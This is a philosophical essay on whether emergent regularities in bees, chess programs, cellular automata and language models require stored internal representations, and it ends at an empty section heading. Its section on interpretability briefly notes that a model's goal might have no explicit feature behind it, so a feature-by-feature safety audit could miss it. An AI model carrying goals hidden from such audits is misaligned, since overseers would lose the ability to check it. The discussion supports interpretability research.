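# Whether Emergent Structure in Learned Systems Requires Stored Internal Representations

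## The question and the parts of a trained network it concerns

Emergence is the appearance in a whole of properties or regularities that its parts lack. Definitions differ on what else the word requires, including what has to happen inside the system. An orderly pattern in a system's behavior, such as a rule, a strategy or a map, may have a counterpart inside the system, such as a written instruction or a stored plan, or it may arise only from the steps the system carries out. Philosophers of mind and biologists have long argued over such cases. The same issue now comes up for artificial neural networks, because their builders set up a learning process and do not write the rules that the finished network follows.

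Honeycomb is an everyday example of hexagonal structure, and early naturalists credited bees with skill in geometry for building it. According to *The hexagonal shape of the honeycomb cells depends on the construction behavior* (Nazzi, 2016), biologists have abandoned that explanation and now accept that bees build round cells, which later become hexagonal. Researchers still dispute whether physical forces or the bees cause the change. *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space* argues that the bees do. On its account, each worker tries to make a round cell of a certain radius, and hexagons form where this attempt runs into the work of neighbours on adjoining cells. Bees would then need no inborn routine for setting walls at 120 degrees. But a comb built with such a routine would look much the same, so only studying the bees can show whether they have one.

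Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are a newer case. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, from prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential American story". The scenery varied, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but the plot mostly stayed the same. A protagonist lives in a small town or comes home to one, finds the community in some minor trouble, and puts things right by reviving a tradition and organising an event. Programmers had coded a story grammar, an explicit set of rules for what happens in a tale and in what order, into older story-writing programs such as TALE-SPIN, but nobody coded one for gpt-4o-mini.

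Rettberg and Wigers make the stronger claim that language models do not explicitly model narrative structure, but their evidence does not establish this. They read the stories but had no access to the workings of the network, where a template that nobody programmed may have formed during training.

### Three questions that run together

Someone who asks whether gpt-4o-mini "really has" a plot template could be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the regularity of the plots counts as emergent. The second is whether anything inside the network represents the plot, meaning that some internal state stands in for the plot and the network uses it that way. The third is whether the network has the cognitive function people attribute to it, for example whether it can properly be said to plan its stories.

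The fact that nobody programmed the template does not by itself show that nothing inside the network represents it, and the lack of a representation would not by itself show that the model does not really plan. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes to speak of emergence in language models only where successful performance comes with new coarse-grained representations inside the network, ones that merge many detailed states into one and still predict what happens next. This makes representation part of the definition of emergence, a choice that needs an argument.

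A pocket calculator adds, on any ordinary understanding of adding, so it has the function. Krakauer and colleagues describe its abilities as engineered rather than emergent, since designers put them there. In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguishes representing a rule from merely executing it. By that distinction, a calculator with a hardwired adding circuit represents the digits it works on but only executes the rule for carrying. If the shaping account is right, the comb also involves no representation of a hexagon, yet it is a good candidate for emergence, and nobody need credit the bees with geometry. The calculator and the comb therefore get the same answer about representation but opposite answers about function and emergence.

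### How a network works and how researchers look inside

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. A language model is trained to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, so that "be" gets a high probability after "To be or not to". A formula called the loss measures how bad the predictions are, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over an enormous number of examples. Developers then usually train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language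 Models*, warn against inferring everything a network can do from the fact that learning to predict tokens shaped its weights.

The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it processes an input, change. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a forward pass begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, a vector. Each layer then makes two additions to it. Attention adds information from other tokens, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the vector for "it" can take in information from "class". A block called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately and adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the two steps, omitting some technicalities, as h′ = h + Attention(h) and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).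 Since every component only adds, the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and all the contributions so far, so researchers can study the contributions one by one. After the last layer, the network turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. In subject–verb agreement, for example, "The keys to the cabinet" takes the plural verb "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the activations encode the subject's grammatical number, a researcher records them for many sentences, trains a small classifier on them to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and tries it on new sentences. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information,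 but the network may not use it.

Researchers look for evidence that a network uses particular information through interventions, which are changes to activations or weights made to see how behaviour changes. Removing a component's contribution is called ablation, and pushing the activations in a chosen direction is called steering. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment on agreement in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations directly impaired its choice of verbs. Almost any damage to a network makes it worse at something, so a good experiment also includes a random change of the same size for comparison.

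### Four places where a structure might be

The weights are the lasting part of a network, and in a weak sense everything it does is in them, since different weights would give different behaviour. To say that an identifiable part of the weights represents a particular rule or goal is a much stronger claim. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) illustrates the difference with an experiment that trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers failed. The paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded, which may be right, though it concedes that other classifiers might have done better. The weights still determined which task each network performed, and running the network would have shown which one it was.

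A structure may instead exist only in the activations, while one computation runs. For example, a model that has just finished a scene might compute a state that represents an upcoming reconciliation, use it for a few sentences, and keep no permanent copy.

Less obviously, a system can also carry information in the order of its processing. Cummins's main case is a chess program that brings its queen out early without any stored goal of doing so, but Cummins also describes a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it checks the capacitors, the program has the information that the power is fine without needing to store it in memory. A standard transformer runs all its layers on every token, so it has fewer conditional steps like this than an ordinary program. Order still matters, because a late layer can work only on what earlier layers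 have contributed.

Finally, the structure may lie only in the output and its interaction with the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right" can lead a visitor to a house without stating where it is, because the layout of the streets determines where those turns lead. A language model's surroundings include its own earlier output. Once a story has opened with a woman returning to a declining town, that opening is part of the input for every later token, and it makes a community festival more likely than a space battle. The plot could take shape this way, with each passage narrowing what can follow, and the network would never need a state that covered the whole plot.

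### Looking for the plot

Two teams have looked for narrative structure inside language models, and their results don't fit neatly into any of these places. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each. Another model divided the stories into events and marked whether each event changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the end of each event to predict the types of later events. For at least the next four events, the probes beat a constant guess based on how common each type was.

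The first half of a story already gives some clues about the rest, so this result could appear without foresight. Jung and colleagues therefore trained matching predictors on numerical summaries of the text alone. The activations had a reliable advantage over these summaries only for the very next event, and stronger text-based predictors might narrow even that. For later events, the experiment gives no reason to think that the activations held more information than the text so far.

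The team also tried steering. In the model OLMo, they took the direction that a probe had linked to social events, meaning events that change something between characters, and added it at every token. At the second-highest strength they tried, this raised the average share of social events in a story by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. In Gemma, where probes had done best, both adding and subtracting the direction at high strength lowered the share and spoiled much of the text. So a probe can succeed even when steering along its direction fails. Even for OLMo, Jung and colleagues do not claim to have found a distinct representation of future events or a fixed plan.

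Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, asked instead which parts of a model become more active as a text becomes more like a story. They scored texts for the prominence of characters, the ordering of events and the vividness of the world. The parts they examined were features, which are patterns in the activations that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to separate from the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 1,211 features that became more active as texts became more story-like, about 0.1 per cent of those available. When they ablated these features, the model became worse at predicting text, and the damage grew with how story-like the text was. The correlation was 0.84, against 0.04 for the same number of random features. Ablating these features also made the model's generated text less story-like than ablating random ones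 did.

Something inside a language model therefore does concern narrative, but it is less certain what the features respond to. Automatic descriptions of many of them mention punctuation and the ends of sentences, and ablating them harmed the generated text in general. Being story-like is also very different from following one particular plot. Neither team studied gpt-4o-mini, so it is still unknown where in the network its small-town plot resides, if it resides there at all.

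### Why interpretability researchers care

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what networks do by their inner workings. Much of the interest in it comes from AI safety, where behaviour alone can mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may carry out quite different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) identifies the field's core working assumption as that networks are built out of features. The paper adds that explaining behaviour by features means explaining it by internal representations.

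This approach will miss any structures that have no such item behind them. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raises this objection to a proposed safety strategy, which is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. The list would cover everything only if each thing a model can do had an explicit item behind it. Smith offers the chess system AlphaZero as a counterexample. It may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. Some variable must record the choice, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. If the same were true of a goal, an auditor with a complete catalogue of features might overlook the goal or certify that the model has none.

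However, AlphaZero's search is a procedure that programmers wrote and placed around a network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of that kind inside a language model's weights. The example shows that a system can work this way, but experiments are needed to find out how much of what language models do is like it. Smith also accepts that networks represent many interesting things explicitly, and thinks looking for features is a good way to find examples of worrying behaviour. Smith objects to using this method as a guarantee that nothing else is there.

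## Information a program has without representing it

Cummins's example of the chess program that brings its queen out early comes from *Brainstorms* (1978), by the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. A chess software designer had criticized a rival's program to Dennett by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

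Dennett used the example against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an inner code and that believing something means standing in a certain computational relation to a formula in that code. Dennett thought this required far too many formulas. Most people have long believed that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, yet it is implausible that they ever formulated this thought, even unconsciously, or derived it from other beliefs. Dennett objected to the assumption that every belief people attribute must match a representation, but did not deny that thinking may require representations of some sort.

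Dennett calls the chess program's habit emergent "in an entirely innocent way". By "innocent" he presumably means that the habit involves nothing beyond the computations, so someone who knew the code and the opponents well enough could predict that the program would bring out its queen. The habit is still emergent because it appears only in a description of whole games, and no single step of the program is about it. Emergence in this sense does not require the program to represent the habit. Krakauer and colleagues propose a standard for language models that does require new internal representations, and the habit would not meet it.

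A program with no line about queens in its text may still construct a goal about them during a game. Suppose a chess program, which Cummins names CHESS, has a general rule that in certain circumstances it should construct the goal of deploying the currently highest-rated piece. If those circumstances regularly arise in the opening, CHESS will regularly construct the goal of deploying its queen. A programmer could find that goal by reading the program's memory in mid-game, and could stop the move by deleting the goal. Cummins begins by setting this case aside as boring, though also all too likely, since it is easy to write programs with such side effects.

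Cummins stipulates that CHESS never constructs a representation of this kind. He pursues a reading on which CHESS still contains the information that the queen should come out early, in a sense that helps explain its play. This is stronger than the alternative reading, that CHESS may merely behave as if it had the goal. Cummins calls such information inexplicit and distinguishes three kinds. He uses "information" loosely and allows it to be false, whereas the philosopher Fred Dretske holds that a system can have the information that something is so only if it is so. The looser use suits the example, because the designer mentioned the program's habit of bringing its queen out early as a fault.

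### Information in the order of steps

Cummins calls information control-implicit when it lies in a program's flow of control, meaning the order in which the program carries out its instructions and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The fault-finder that checks capacitors has this kind of information about the power supply.

A similar arrangement could bring the queen out. Suppose a programmer tries to hold the queen back by having CHESS examine the moves of its lowest-rated pieces first and go on to a higher-rated piece only when it has found no acceptable move. (Cummins warns that this would be a very bad way to build a chess program.) The programmer designed the scoring mainly for the middle game and endgame, so it gives a lot of weight to aggressiveness, but aggressive moves are harder to make in the opening. If a move needs, say, 50 points to be acceptable, and none of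 the other pieces' moves score above 30, CHESS will reach the queen within its first few turns. In effect, it assumes much too early that only a queen move will do.

This program's information about early queen moves lies in the combination of a search order, which the programmer chose to delay the queen, and a scoring rule that does not mention the queen. No part of the program concerns early queen moves, so the programmer could not remove the habit by deleting a faulty line. The programmer would have to change the combination, for instance by giving aggressiveness less weight during the first ten moves.

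### Information in the surroundings

Domain-implicit information depends on the world in which a system operates, as directions to a house depend on the streets. Cummins stresses that nobody can infer the location of the house from the directions and the starting point alone. Someone with separate directions to Cummins's house and to that of a friend, Paul, might be unable to tell whether the two live in the same place without following the directions or tracing them on a detailed map. If the directions use parked cars as landmarks, they will work on most evenings, when the neighbours are home, but at other times they may lead to the wrong place.

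In the chess version, the opponents' replies correspond to the streets. CHESS's tactics for gaining early control of the centre are not very good. Strong opponents can exploit the resulting position so that CHESS can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen, and because they tend to respond in similar ways, this happens in game after game. Cummins thinks it misleading to say that this CHESS thinks its queen should come out, since if anyone has that goal it is the opponent. The flaw is still in the program, just as directions that lead to the bus depot are bad directions even though where they lead also depends on the streets.

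Better tactics for the centre would remove the habit, and different opponents might too, so changing opponents would help distinguish this version of CHESS from the one with the misjudged scoring. Weak players would not know how to exploit the position in the centre, so the program with poor tactics should keep its queen at home more often against them. The program with the misjudged scoring should still bring its queen out, because it underrates its other opening moves whoever it plays.

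### Rules that a program executes

In the 1970s, AI researchers argued over whether to give programs knowledge as procedures that apply it or as declarative propositions from which a program can reason. They ended this procedural-declarative controversy by agreeing that the choice depends on what is convenient for the task, and in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott told colleagues never to talk about it again. Cummins reopened it because the researchers had overlooked a difference in the knowledge the two kinds of program have.

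FIXIT is an imaginary expert system that diagnoses faults in appliances. Programmers write such systems as sets of productions, which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, perform this action". The program performs the action whenever something in its working memory matches the condition. One production in FIXIT might be "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". Most people instead believe that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in. From this belief and the goal of starting the appliance, they infer that they should check the plug.

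The production leads to the plug faster, but the belief has more uses. Someone who wants to change the blade of an electric saw can infer from the belief that unplugging the saw will keep it from starting, which the production doesn't help with. Cummins therefore rejects the standard view that the two are the same knowledge in different formats. A system with the production knows what to do without having to figure it out, as a system with the belief must.

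A system can also have the production itself either as a rule in memory that it can consult or as an instruction in the program it executes. Cummins compares an instruction to the "rule" that a rubber band follows, which is to stretch if pulled. The band executes this rule but represents it only in a degenerate sense.

The corresponding version of CHESS has an instruction in its program to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. When CHESS executes this instruction, it is disposed to bring the queen out early, and the information lies in whatever physical structure gives it that disposition. A programmer could remove the disposition by deleting the instruction or, in a hardwired machine, by changing the circuit.

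This version fits Dennett's story less well than the others, because Dennett reported that the program contained no such line. The habit is also not emergent, even in the innocent sense, because the programmer wrote down exactly the behaviour that occurred. CHESS does not represent the rule in any of the three versions, but its habit is emergent only when it comes from the search order or the opponents' replies. The lack of a representation therefore cannot be what makes a habit emergent.

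The line about the queen could be called an explicit representation, since it sits in the computer's memory and causes the queen to move. Cummins answers that it is a representation to the interpreter, the software that carries out the program line by line, and not to CHESS. CHESS is the system that results, and it has no access to the line. A critic could object that this separation is arbitrary because CHESS and the interpreter are one computer under two descriptions. But engineers could also build CHESS as a special-purpose circuit that played the same games, with no such line to read. The objection therefore works at most against programs that run as software, and even there CHESS cannot reason about the line.

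### Executing a rule and believing it

Cummins concludes that the CHESS with this instruction does not believe that it should bring its queen out early, although its programmer evidently did. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. A system believes something only if it has a representation with that content, which it can use as a premise in reasoning and reassess in the light of evidence.
2. A system that merely executes a rule has no representation of the rule or of anything with comparable content.
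3. The system therefore cannot use the rule as a premise or weigh evidence against it.
4. So the system does not believe the rule.

The second premise is true of CHESS by stipulation, so the argument depends on the first. One reason to accept the first is that a belief affects much more than one kind of move. If CHESS believed that early queen moves were good, it could conclude that it should clear a path for the queen, or expect other strong players to bring theirs out. It could also revise the belief after fifty defeats. The instruction only produces queen moves, and fifty defeats leave it unchanged. CHESS does have states that come closer to beliefs, such as its record of the current position, which it can use in many calculations and updates after every move.

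The premise is too strong, however, if it means that the system must have stored the representation in advance. The belief about zebras and overcoats would fail this requirement, even though anyone can use it as a premise when the subject comes up and would give it up on seeing a herd of zebras in coats. A better version would require only that the system can produce the representation when needed. CHESS fails this test too, so the conclusion stands, but it now depends on what CHESS cannot do with the rule, not just on the rule's absence from its memory.

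A common reply is that CHESS has procedural knowledge of the rule, in the way that people know how to swim. Cummins grants that ordinary usage allows this to some extent, but points out that nobody credits a rubber band with knowing how to stretch. He reserves the term "procedural knowledge" for systems that keep their productions in memory. The rubber band comparison is a little unfair, because CHESS responds to a represented position and can play well or badly, which may be good reason to credit it with know-how. But that know-how would not justify the designer's remark, because knowing how to play an opening with an early queen is different from thinking that one should.

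"Styles of Mental Representation" (Dennett, 1982) distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representations, as Spitzer explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An explicit representation is one that a system physically stores and can interpret and use. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones, as "Eeyore has ears" follows from "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". This sense of "implicit" is narrower than Cummins's, since the location of a house does not follow logically from the directions to it. The rules of arithmetic in a hardwired pocket calculator are tacit, whereas an entry for 2 + 2 in a lookup table would be explicit.

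Spitzer argues that tacit representations are genuine representations because they meet Dretske's two conditions, which are that they carry information and have the function of carrying it. This looks too generous. A manufacturer designs a rubber band to stretch, and the structure of the rubber makes it stretch, so by similar reasoning the band would represent how to stretch. Spitzer could answer that only things with know-how qualify, but would then have to explain why the calculator has know-how and the band doesn't. Until someone explains that, calling both the queen rule and the record of the queen's position "representations" hides the difference Cummins wanted to mark.

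Dennett defends the designer's remark more directly, by arguing that attributing a belief has only to predict what the system will do. In *Brainstorms*, he imagines a robot, Ruth, whose inner processes model those of a woman called Mary as perfectly as you like. Another robot, Sally, has a program that is equivalent to Ruth's but computes differently. Dennett holds that if Mary believes something, so do Ruth and Sally, because attributing the belief predicts the actions of all three equally well. Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's, but attributions of belief are not supposed to explain those.

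Dennett calls programs equivalent if they determine the same complex set of dispositions. The versions of CHESS are not equivalent in this sense, because they behave differently against weak opponents, and a CHESS with a real belief about queens could behave differently from all of them after a run of defeats. These differences don't matter to an opponent in the middle of a game, for whom "It thinks it should get its queen out early" is good advice about every version. But the same sentence is a poor guide for a programmer repairing CHESS, because it suggests that the program contains an opinion to correct. Cummins's classification supports predictions that the attribution alone does not, so even someone who judges attributions by their predictive success has a reason to adopt the classification.

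Fodor could accept much of this too. According to *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005), Fodor requires explicit representation only in "core cases", where a thought is active and helps to cause behaviour, and he allows that a system may follow hardwired rules. Some rules have to be hardwired, because a system that had to consult a representation of every rule it followed would need a further rule for applying each one, and so on without end. A hardwired rule about queens is a counterexample to Fodor only if CHESS believes the rule, and Cummins denies that it does.

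### Trained networks

Programmers also write instructions for a neural network, but these specify only the general arithmetic of its units. The instructions can be the same for a network that plays chess and one that completes sentences, and none of them concerns queens. Cummins maintains that explanations by inexplicit information always appeal to rules that the system executes. Applying such explanations to a trained network therefore requires specifying its rules.

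Domain-implicit information causes the least trouble, because it never depended on an instruction about the queen. A network could learn weak tactics for the centre, and strong opponents could then draw its queen out. If the network had learned by playing copies of itself, the habit of bringing its queen out might depend on how those copies respond, and might disappear against human players. Researchers could test this by changing the opponents, without looking inside the network.

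A network that performs the same operations on every input can hold less control-implicit information. Some language models include a router, which sends each token through only a few of many MLP blocks, and the choice of blocks can then carry information much as the current instruction does in the fault-finder. Language models also generate text in order, but their earlier words remain in the input. A model that writes "the power supply is OK" before turning to the capacitors can draw on that explicit record, which the fault-finder did not need.

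Executed rules are the hardest case, because it is unclear whether the weights are program or data. They are data for the software that reads them from a file to run the network, and for the training algorithm that rewrites them. But the network itself has no access to its weights, just as CHESS has no access to its program file. The weights determine what the network does with an input but are not part of that input. If we follow Cummins and separate CHESS from its interpreter, the weights are part of what the network executes.

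This comparison fails for individual rules. The instruction in CHESS is a separate line, which a programmer can read and delete. Steiner describes superpositional storage, in which the same connections help store many contents at once. A network that stores things this way may have no group of weights that belongs to the queen habit alone. It is then hard to say what makes it true that the network executes a rule about queens rather than merely conforming to one. Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge addresses this problem.

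Spitzer extends Dennett's idea of tacit representation to networks, but calling the weights tacit representations does not show that they work as representations. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls that when he was a graduate student among network researchers in the 1980s, he asked how exactly the nodes or connections were supposed to do this. They often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

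Training also complicates the argument about belief. Fifty defeats do not change the instruction in CHESS, but during training they can weaken a network's tendency to bring its queen out, so the tendency responds to something like evidence. Cummins observes in a note that a system able to alter its own productions must have them as rules and not as instructions. This does not show that the network's tendency is knowledge, because in ordinary training a separate algorithm alters the weights, and it can do this without representing any claim about queens. Once training ends, further defeats leave the weights unchanged.

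A language model could have the queen rule in either way. If a user writes in the prompt that the queen should come out early, the rule is part of the input, and the model may be able to weigh it against other statements, apply it to someone else's game, or drop it when the user reports a string of losses. If the habit comes from training, the model may be unable to do any of this. It might bring its queen out early in game after game but advise against doing so when someone asks about good openings. By Cummins's criteria, a model that could not use the rule in its reasoning at all would be executing the rule without believing it.

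## Definitions of emergence and what each requires

The loosest definition of emergence requires only that a whole have some property of a kind that its parts cannot have. Mark Bedau calls this nominal emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. His example is a circle, whose points have no shape. But anyone who knows that the points are all the same distance from a centre can immediately tell that they form a circle, so little seems to have emerged. David Chalmers (2002) points out in *Varieties of Emergence* that even file cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties by this standard. Stricter definitions therefore add a condition. If that condition were representation, a pattern that arises only from a system's procedure could not count as emergent.

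### Strong emergence

Chalmers calls a large-scale phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the small scale. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. The argument is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. On this view, brain states determine conscious states, but only through laws of nature beyond those of physics.

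The philosopher Timothy O'Connor adds the requirement that a strongly emergent property must influence the parts directly, beyond the effects that the parts have on one another. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) finds such a power uncomfortably like magic. He also complains that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry as scientific evidence, though most were then about 25 years old.

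Neither definition mentions representation, and having a representation would not help a system meet either one. One version of Cummins's program CHESS stores in memory the goal of deploying its queen, yet everything it does follows from its code and its opponent's moves. A trained network's output likewise follows from its weights and input, and anyone who had both could calculate it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore sets strong emergence aside in its discussion of deep learning. Someone who shares Chalmers's view could make an exception for consciousness if a network were conscious.

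### Weak emergence

Bedau calls weak emergence "innocent", the word Dennett used for the chess program's habit. Bedau defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the small-scale rules and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside or happens by chance. Simulating the system means applying its rules one step at a time, so predicting twice as far ahead takes roughly twice the work.

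Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell stays live only if it has two or three live neighbours. The R pentomino is a starting pattern of five live cells that spreads irregularly and throws off smaller patterns. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. The pattern stabilises after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells, and Bedau counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

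In a simpler system, which Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell becomes live if any neighbour is live, and live cells never die. A single live cell then grows into a square 2t + 1 cells wide after t steps. Anyone can work out the millionth step without simulating the earlier ones, so nothing in Spreading Life is weakly emergent, although its cells affect one another just as locally as those in the Game of Life.

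Chalmers uses "weak emergence" differently, for a phenomenon that is unexpected given the small-scale rules. Whether a phenomenon qualifies therefore depends on the observer, whereas under Bedau's definition it depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If a mathematician discovered a short cut for the R pentomino, that would show that the end of its growth had never been weakly emergent. This makes claims of weak emergence hard to prove. Bedau knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a short cut, but argues that the claim has good empirical support.

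Bedau's test separates two versions of CHESS, neither of which represents anything about early queen moves. In the version with misjudged scoring, someone who knows how the program rates moves can deduce that the queen will come out early without playing a game. In the version with weak tactics in the centre, someone would probably have to play the games out to discover that strong opponents draw out the queen. Only the second habit is a good candidate for weak emergence, because the test depends on how hard a habit is to derive from the rules, not on what the program represents.

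### Coarse-graining

Physicists often connect emergence with coarse-graining. The temperature of a gas, for example, averages over the motions of its molecules, and engineers can predict a great deal from it without tracking individual molecules. For Krakauer and colleagues, any claim of emergence requires at least a compressed description that still predicts. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2026) defines emergence by a map that merges many small-scale states into one without losing predictive power.

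To state the condition exactly, let x be the complete small-scale state of a system and F the rule that takes it forward one step, so that Fᵏ(x) is the state after k steps. Let π be the merging map, which gives some different states the same merged state. The system has a coarse-graining if there is a large-scale rule G such that, for a fixed number of steps k and every starting state x,

π(Fᵏ(x)) = G(π(x)).

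The left side runs the detailed system for k steps and then merges the result, while the right side merges first and then applies the large-scale rule once. If the two always agree, someone who cares only about the merged state can discard the details at the start.

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such maps in elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1, so every block of 1s loses a cell from each end at each step. We can merge the cells in pairs and call a pair 1 only if both its cells are 1. All cells beyond the ends of the row below are 0.

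| Small steps taken | Cells, grouped in pairs | Merged row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01 11 11 11 11 10 00 11 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 00 11 11 11 11 00 00 00 | (not needed) |
| 2 | 00 01 11 11 10 00 00 00 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 |

Applying rule 128 once to the first merged row, treating each pair as a single cell, gives the last merged row. The same is true for any starting row. After two small steps, a cell is 1 only if it and the two nearest cells on each side were all 1 at the start. Both cells of a pair are therefore 1 only if all six cells in that pair and the pairs beside it were 1, which is what rule 128 requires when applied to pairs. In the notation above, k is 2 and G is rule 128 again.

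No cell stores the rule for pairs. Each cell holds only a single 0 or 1, and the rule that updates it takes three cells as input, without reference to pairs. Shifting the boundaries between pairs one cell to the right would leave the large-scale rule unchanged.

Rule 128 also shows that a system can have a coarse-graining without being weakly emergent. A cell is 1 after t steps if and only if every cell within t places of it was 1 at the start, so its state can be found without simulating each step, much as in Spreading Life. Rule 146 is a more impressive case because its rows look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld merged its cells in threes, calling a triplet 1 only if all three cells were 1, and found that the triplets follow rule 128. Large solid blocks of 1s therefore shrink at a predictable rate, even though the detail around them is very hard to predict.

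### Flocks, ant trails and gliders

In computer models of flocking, such as Craig Reynolds's "boids", each simulated bird keeps a little distance from its neighbours, matches their heading and stays close to them. The birds turn together around obstacles, although none of their rules refers to a flock. The flocking is not strongly emergent, since anyone can derive it by running the program. The exact shape of the flock after a thousand steps may well be weakly emergent.

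A coarse-graining is easy to find for a simplified flock in which any two birds that affect each other change velocity by equal and opposite amounts. The changes cancel out in the average, so the centre of the flock moves at a constant velocity. Here π keeps only the position of the centre and the average velocity, G adds the velocity to the position, and k is 1. No bird has to work out where the centre is. Real birds may not influence one another so evenly, so the prediction would be approximate for them at best. The model shows that flocking does not require birds to have a representation of their flock, but it cannot establish that real birds lack one.

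Ant trails differ from flocks because the pattern leaves a record. Ants lay down a chemical that attracts other ants, which add more of it. When two routes lead to the same food, ants on the shorter one get back sooner, so the chemical builds up faster there and draws still more ants. The colony can settle on the shorter route without any ant comparing the two. The amount of chemical on each route then roughly predicts how many ants will take it next, regardless of which ants they are. This record is on the ground, not inside any ant, and the definitions so far apply whether or not we call it a representation of the route.

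In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that cycles through four phases and moves one cell diagonally each cycle. On an otherwise empty grid, an observer can merge the four phases and use only the glider's position and direction to predict where it will be. The prediction fails if the glider runs into something, so this coarse-graining works only for some starting states. The grid contains only live and dead cells, with no separate entry for "glider". By Bedau's test, a lone glider's motion is not weakly emergent because it is so easy to predict, but whether a random arrangement of cells will soon produce a glider usually is.

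### Cheapness and the eye of the describer

In a 1990 text that he later appended to *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers concluded that emergence "is a psychological property". Whether people call a property emergent depends partly on their interests and on how hard they find the property to deduce. Others object that too many things count as emergent. Bedau grants that even a knife's capacity to slice bread might be weakly emergent from the behaviour of its molecules, but replies that weak emergence is common and only some cases deserve study.

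Coarse-graining gives a good answer to the objection that emergence depends on who describes the system. People choose the map π, but the small-scale rule F determines whether any large-scale rule G can predict the merged states. Suppose someone merges the cells of rule 128 differently and calls a pair 1 if at least one of its cells is 1. The rows 11 11 11 and 01 01 01 then both merge to 1 1 1. After two steps, the middle pair of the first row is still 11, which merges to 1, while the second row is all 0s, so its middle pair merges to 0. No large-scale rule can produce both results from the same merged row.

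*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Jessica Wilson's objection that Bedau's definition of weak emergence describes only the limits of what people can know. Bedau accepts this for some cases. A messy arrangement in the Game of Life might happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders, and the only explanation would be the history of each cell involved. A glider gun is a pattern that emits gliders regularly, in one example every 46 steps. It would have produced the same stream even if something had destroyed the first six gliders, or if a different arrangement of cells had made up a gun of the same kind. Bedau takes such regularities to be real features of the system. This seems right, but the gun differs from the messy arrangement because a large-scale description predicts its behaviour, which is closer to the coarse-graining condition than to the need for simulation.

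The objection that the condition is too easy to satisfy is harder to answer. A map that merges every state into one always satisfies it, and predicts only that the one state will continue. Even without such maps, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, and they suspect that more computing power would let them coarse-grain the other 16. Some of these coarse-grainings provide very little information. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but one of its coarse-grainings tracks only a five-cell pattern that the rule never produces, and predicts that the pattern will be absent.

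The bare condition is therefore easy to meet, and a useful claim of emergence has to include how much the merged description predicts and how much detail it leaves out. Krakauer and colleagues add a different requirement, that a language model form the merged description internally. A map can predict well without meeting that requirement, as the map for rule 128 does.

### Abilities that appear with scale

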